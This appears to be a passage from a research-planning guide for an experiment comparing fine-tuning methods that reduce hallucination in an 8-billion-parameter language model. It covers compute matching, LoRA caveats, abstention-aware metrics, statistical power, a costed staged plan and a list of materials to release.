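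| Prompted control | Starting checkpoint, told to abstain if unsure | What a prompt achieves without training |
| SFT, reference answers | Correct answers from outside the model | Whether unfamiliar facts do harm |
| SFT, own answers | The model's own responses that passed a factual check | Whether familiar text avoids that harm |
| SFT, abstention labels | "I don't know" where the model usually fails | Whether imitation can teach selective abstention |
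| DPO | Pairs of factual and false responses | Whether showing the model its errors helps |
| RLHF | A reward model fitted to people's preferences | What happens when the reward doesn't check facts |
| Factual reward | A reward from checking each new response | Whether correcting current errors helps further |

All six trained arms start from the same checkpoint and use the same 4,000 prompts. Half of the prompts are short questions with known answers, and the other half ask for a longer answer, such as a biography. The opening paragraphs of an encyclopedia entry can serve as the reference for the longer answers.

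The starting checkpoint generates eight responses to each prompt, and a training judge marks each one as passing or failing. Three arms can share these responses. SFT on the model's own answers uses a passing response of reasonable length. DPO pairs a passing response with a failing one of similar length. The abstention arm trains on "I don't know" when too few of the eight responses pass, and on the reference answer otherwise. The group should generate new responses for each seed, because otherwise the spread between seeds will leave out the variation that comes from sampling them.

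RLHF and the factual reward should use the same algorithm, such as GRPO, so that only the reward differs. The reward model for RLHF can be trained on a public dataset of human preferences. The factual reward can be the three-valued reward for short answers and the whole-response reward for long ones. The factual-reward arm must use the same training judge as the arms that share the candidates, since gains from a better judge could otherwise be mistaken for gains from a better method.

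The main test uses one prompt that lets the model abstain. The group chooses the wording by trying four versions on the starting checkpoint, then uses it for every trained model. This slightly favours the control, which makes any gain from training more convincing. Small changes to a prompt can affect results a lot. In a test on questions about British public services, the Open Data Institute (ODI) found that giving models examples to follow made their answers shorter and less accurate.

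### Equal data or equal compute

Arms that use the same prompts can still need different amounts of compute. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read or write a token, and about six to train on it. The table applies this rule to the 2,000 longer prompts; the short questions add little compute. In the table, an 8-billion-parameter model writes 400 tokens per response, and a 32-billion-parameter judge reads 5,000 tokens to check each response.

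| Arm | Total compute, with SFT on reference answers = 1 |
|---|---|
| SFT, reference answers | 1 |
| RLHF, with an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model | 16 |
| SFT, own answers | 137 |
| SFT, abstention labels | 137 |
| DPO | 139 |
| Factual reward | 147 |

The RLHF figure rises to 36 if the group has to train its own reward model on 20,000 preference pairs. In the factual-reward arm, the judge uses 91% of the compute. A paper that matches arms by training steps or by the tested model's own compute does not count that compute.

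Methods can be compared on equal data, where every arm gets the same prompts, or on equal compute, where every arm gets the same total compute, including what is used to generate candidate responses and compute rewards. The first shows which method makes the best use of the prompts, and the second shows which makes the best use of a compute budget. Neither is right for every purpose. For example, SFT on reference answers would have to go over its examples 147 times to use as much compute as the factual reward, and Gekhman and colleagues found that long training on unfamiliar facts is harmful.

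Equal data is more practical for the main comparison, with GPU-hours reported for each arm. Here, four of the six arms (the two kinds of SFT that use the judge, DPO, and the factual reward) also differ by only 7% in compute. A group that cares most about compute can add another version of SFT on reference answers, using the saved GPU-hours to train on new questions instead of making repeated passes.

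The factual-reward arm may still have too little training. At 16 prompts per step, 4,000 prompts last for 250 steps, while Chen and colleagues typically trained for 2,000 steps. If the tuning score is still rising when training ends, the group should report that and not conclude that the method has reached its limit.

### Low-rank training

Ordinary training changes every parameter and keeps several extra numbers for each one. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 128 gigabytes, more than a single 80-gigabyte GPU can hold. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix of parameters W, it uses

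W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A,

where A and B are narrow matrices, r is the rank, which sets how narrow they are, and α scales the change. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, A and B together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The frozen model takes up about 16 gigabytes, so training can fit on one GPU. DPO and GRPO also need the starting checkpoint for comparison, and the program can recover it by switching the addition off. The trained additions, called adapters, are small enough to publish for every run.

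The evidence on whether LoRA matches full training is mostly encouraging, but it doesn't concern hallucination. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) found that LoRA matched full training on small and medium-sized sets of examples, and that it did so in reinforcement learning on mathematics even with a rank of 1. LoRA did worse when the data exceeded what the adapter could store, or when the adapter covered only the attention layers. It also needed a learning rate about ten times higher, so a group can't reuse settings from full training.

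*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared LoRA with full training on code and mathematics. Models trained with LoRA usually learned less but kept more of their other abilities. A hallucination study that uses LoRA could therefore understate the harm from unfamiliar facts under full SFT, and make SFT on reference answers look safer than it is.

Results may also not carry over to larger models. In 2026, for example, Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the attention layers protected old facts in the smallest model they tested but not in the two larger ones, though they didn't test LoRA.

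After the main test, the group can run three checks on short questions. Two of them train all parameters, once with the best arm and once with SFT on reference answers. The third repeats the best arm with LoRA on a larger model. With a two-point spread between seeds, one full-parameter run would have to differ from the average of three LoRA runs by about five points for the difference to mean much. These checks can catch a large reversal, but they can't show that full-parameter training and LoRA are equivalent.

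### Measuring the final models

Every model answers the short test questions twice, once with a prompt that lets it abstain and once with a prompt that tells it to give its best answer regardless. As in the tests by Chen and colleagues, the forced answers show what the model can still recall. If correct answers fall only when the model may abstain, training has made it too cautious. If they fall in both runs, the model has probably also lost knowledge or the ability to use it.

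The group should plot each model's wrong answers, as a share of all questions, against its abstentions. A line for random abstention makes the plot easier to read. If the starting checkpoint gets a share q of its attempted answers wrong, a model that abstained at random on a share a of the questions would have a wrong-answer rate of

q · (1 − a).

Two Llama results from *KARL* show how to compare a model's error rate with that of random abstention. On Natural Questions, KARL abstained on 40.6% of the questions and answered 16.7% of all questions wrong. Random abstention at the same rate would have left 34.9% wrong, so KARL reduced errors far more than abstaining at random would have. On ARC-Challenge, the R-Tuning model abstained on 87.8% of the questions and got 1.9% wrong. Random abstention would have left 2.2% wrong, so the model's low error rate came almost entirely from abstaining so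 often.

The forced answers also provide a stricter baseline without any more model runs. The group ranks the starting checkpoint's answers by the probability the model gave them, then replaces the least probable ones with abstentions, a few at a time, and plots the number of wrong answers left at each level of abstention. If a trained model doesn't fall below this curve, a simple probability cutoff might have worked as well. The group would have to choose that cutoff on the tuning questions, since cutoffs don't always carry over to new questions.

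For long answers, plotting the number of unsupported claims per response against the number of supported claims serves the same purpose. A model that merely writes less will have fewer of both.

The held-out judge should be an open model from a different family than either the tested model or the training judge. It will probably need to be larger than the tested model, because general-purpose judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters have performed poorly. The group picks it in the pilot by comparing several candidates' judgments with human labels, and doesn't use it to choose checkpoints.

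Utility tests should cover instruction following, mathematics and code, preferably with answers that a program can check. They need enough questions to rule out a meaningful loss. Suppose a group tests a model on 1,000 mathematics problems before and after training. The average score stays the same, but the result changes on 10% of the problems, and the standard deviation across three seeds is one percentage point. The margin of error is about 2.3 points, so the group could rule out a three-point loss but not a two-point one. If the group also uses utility scores to choose checkpoints, it should calculate those scores on problems that aren't in the final test.

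### A staged plan and its price

The work goes in stages so that a mistake in the prompts or the judge comes to light before the expensive steps.

1. Run a labelled pilot. The two controls and one trial SFT model each answer 40 long-form tuning prompts. Two people separately label 100 claims from each. The group uses the labels to rewrite unclear rules and choose the held-out judge, and the responses to estimate the number of claims and how closely errors cluster. If the starting checkpoint gets nearly everything right or wrong, the prompts need replacing.
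2. Train the models. Four trial configurations for each of the six methods make 24 runs. The group then trains the best configuration of each method with three new seeds, which makes 18 final runs, and saves ten checkpoints from each.
3. Screen the checkpoints with short answers. Each of the 180 checkpoints answers 500 tuning questions with both prompts. For every run, the group keeps the checkpoint with the highest net score among those that lose no more than three points of forced-answer accuracy. If none qualifies, it keeps the last one and reports that the run failed this check. The 24 trial models take the same test when the group chooses the configurations.
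4. Test the 18 final models. Each answers 1,000 new short questions with both prompts and 150 long-form prompts with the offer to abstain. The long-form test produces 2,700 responses and, at 20 claims each, about 54,000 claim judgments. The two controls add 300 responses and 6,000 judgments.
5. Check the judge and the training setup. People label 1,000 claims from the final test, 300 from each of the two arms in the main comparison and the rest from the other six. The group then runs the three checks on LoRA.

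The prices below use the earlier assumptions of $2.50 per GPU-hour, $20 per hour of labelling, 12 claims labelled per hour and one claim judged per second. The training price includes double the time, to allow for failed runs. The prices exclude wages for anyone other than the labellers.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Labelling hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pilot | 3 | 50 | $1,010 |
| Trial and final training | 220 | 0 | $550 |
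| Short-answer screening | 10 | 0 | $25 |
| Final tests | 45 | 0 | $110 |
| Final human labels | 0 | 167 | $3,330 |
| Checks on LoRA | 40 | 0 | $100 |
| Total | 318 | 217 | about $5,100 |

Labelling accounts for about 85% of the cost. Using GPT-5.6 Terra to extract and judge the long-form claims would make the test harder to repeat and would cost about $400, compared with about $42 for the open judge. A group with half the budget should drop some training methods and keep three seeds for the rest. It could leave out RLHF, for example, if it already knows it wants to reward accuracy.

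To find the smallest difference that the long-form test can detect, suppose that 25% of claims are false and that claims in the same response have a correlation of 0.2. The share of false claims then has a variance of 0.045 between responses. If two models' shares on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between them has the same variance. With a two-point spread between seeds, the standard error for one trained arm against the prompted control is

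√(0.02²/3 + 0.045/150) = 0.021, or 2.1 points.

To be detected with 80% power, a difference must be 2.80 times its standard error, or 5.8 points. The minimum rises to about six points after allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from three seeds. It is about seven points when comparing two trained arms, and about eight if the group tests all six arms against the control with the Bonferroni correction.

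These figures refer to the rate the judge measures. Correcting the main comparison with 300 human labels from each arm raises the smallest detectable difference from six points to eight or nine, if the judge is about as accurate as the one in the earlier example. The short-answer test can detect a difference of about five points if training changes 15% of the results.

If the effects were as large as those Chen and colleagues reported for their 8-billion-parameter model, the plan would easily detect the 24-point gain from the whole-response reward. DPO's 8.5-point gain would be close to the smallest the plan could detect after correction. Detecting SFT's one-point gain would take more than 30 seeds, even with unlimited prompts.

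Before the final test, the group should publish a dated plan that names the main comparison. A description such as "factual reward against the prompted control, measured by the share of false claims in long answers" is specific enough. The plan should also include updated sample sizes, because the pilot will replace some of the assumptions above.

### What to release

Other groups can't recalculate a hallucination rate from a paper that reports only the rate. Given the responses and claims, another group could judge all 60,000 long-form claims using a better model for about $42 of GPU time, without training a model or generating new responses. It could also use a different definition of hallucination or count abstentions differently.

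Batzner and colleagues' format for Every Eval Ever is a good starting point. One file describes the model, settings and scores, and a second holds the individual prompts and responses. Their software converts results from three common harnesses to this format. The group can add a linked file for verdicts on individual claims, since each response has many.

Publishing the test questions means that later models may train on them. Anyone testing a model trained after the release should therefore write new questions, although the old responses will remain useful for comparing judges. The release should include:

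- the dated plan, with every later change and the reason for it;
- the name, version and checksum of the starting checkpoint, and the adapters from all 18 final runs;
- the training code, software versions, seeds and settings, including those of the trial configurations that lost;
- the training data for each arm, with the candidate responses and the training judge's verdicts;
- the training, tuning and test questions, with their reference answers and the rule used to split them;
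- the exact prompts for the tested models, the claim extractor and both judges;
- the evidence snapshot and its date, or the addresses and access dates of any pages that the group may not republish;
- every response in its original form, including abstentions, unfinished answers and responses from failed runs;
- every extracted claim, with the evidence the judge saw, its verdict and the version of the judge;
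- each person's labels from before any discussion, the agreed labels and the labelling rules, without the labellers' names;
- the code that turns these files into every published number, with confidence intervals;
- the GPU-hours, tokens, fees and hours of human work for each arm, with training, rewards and testing listed separately.
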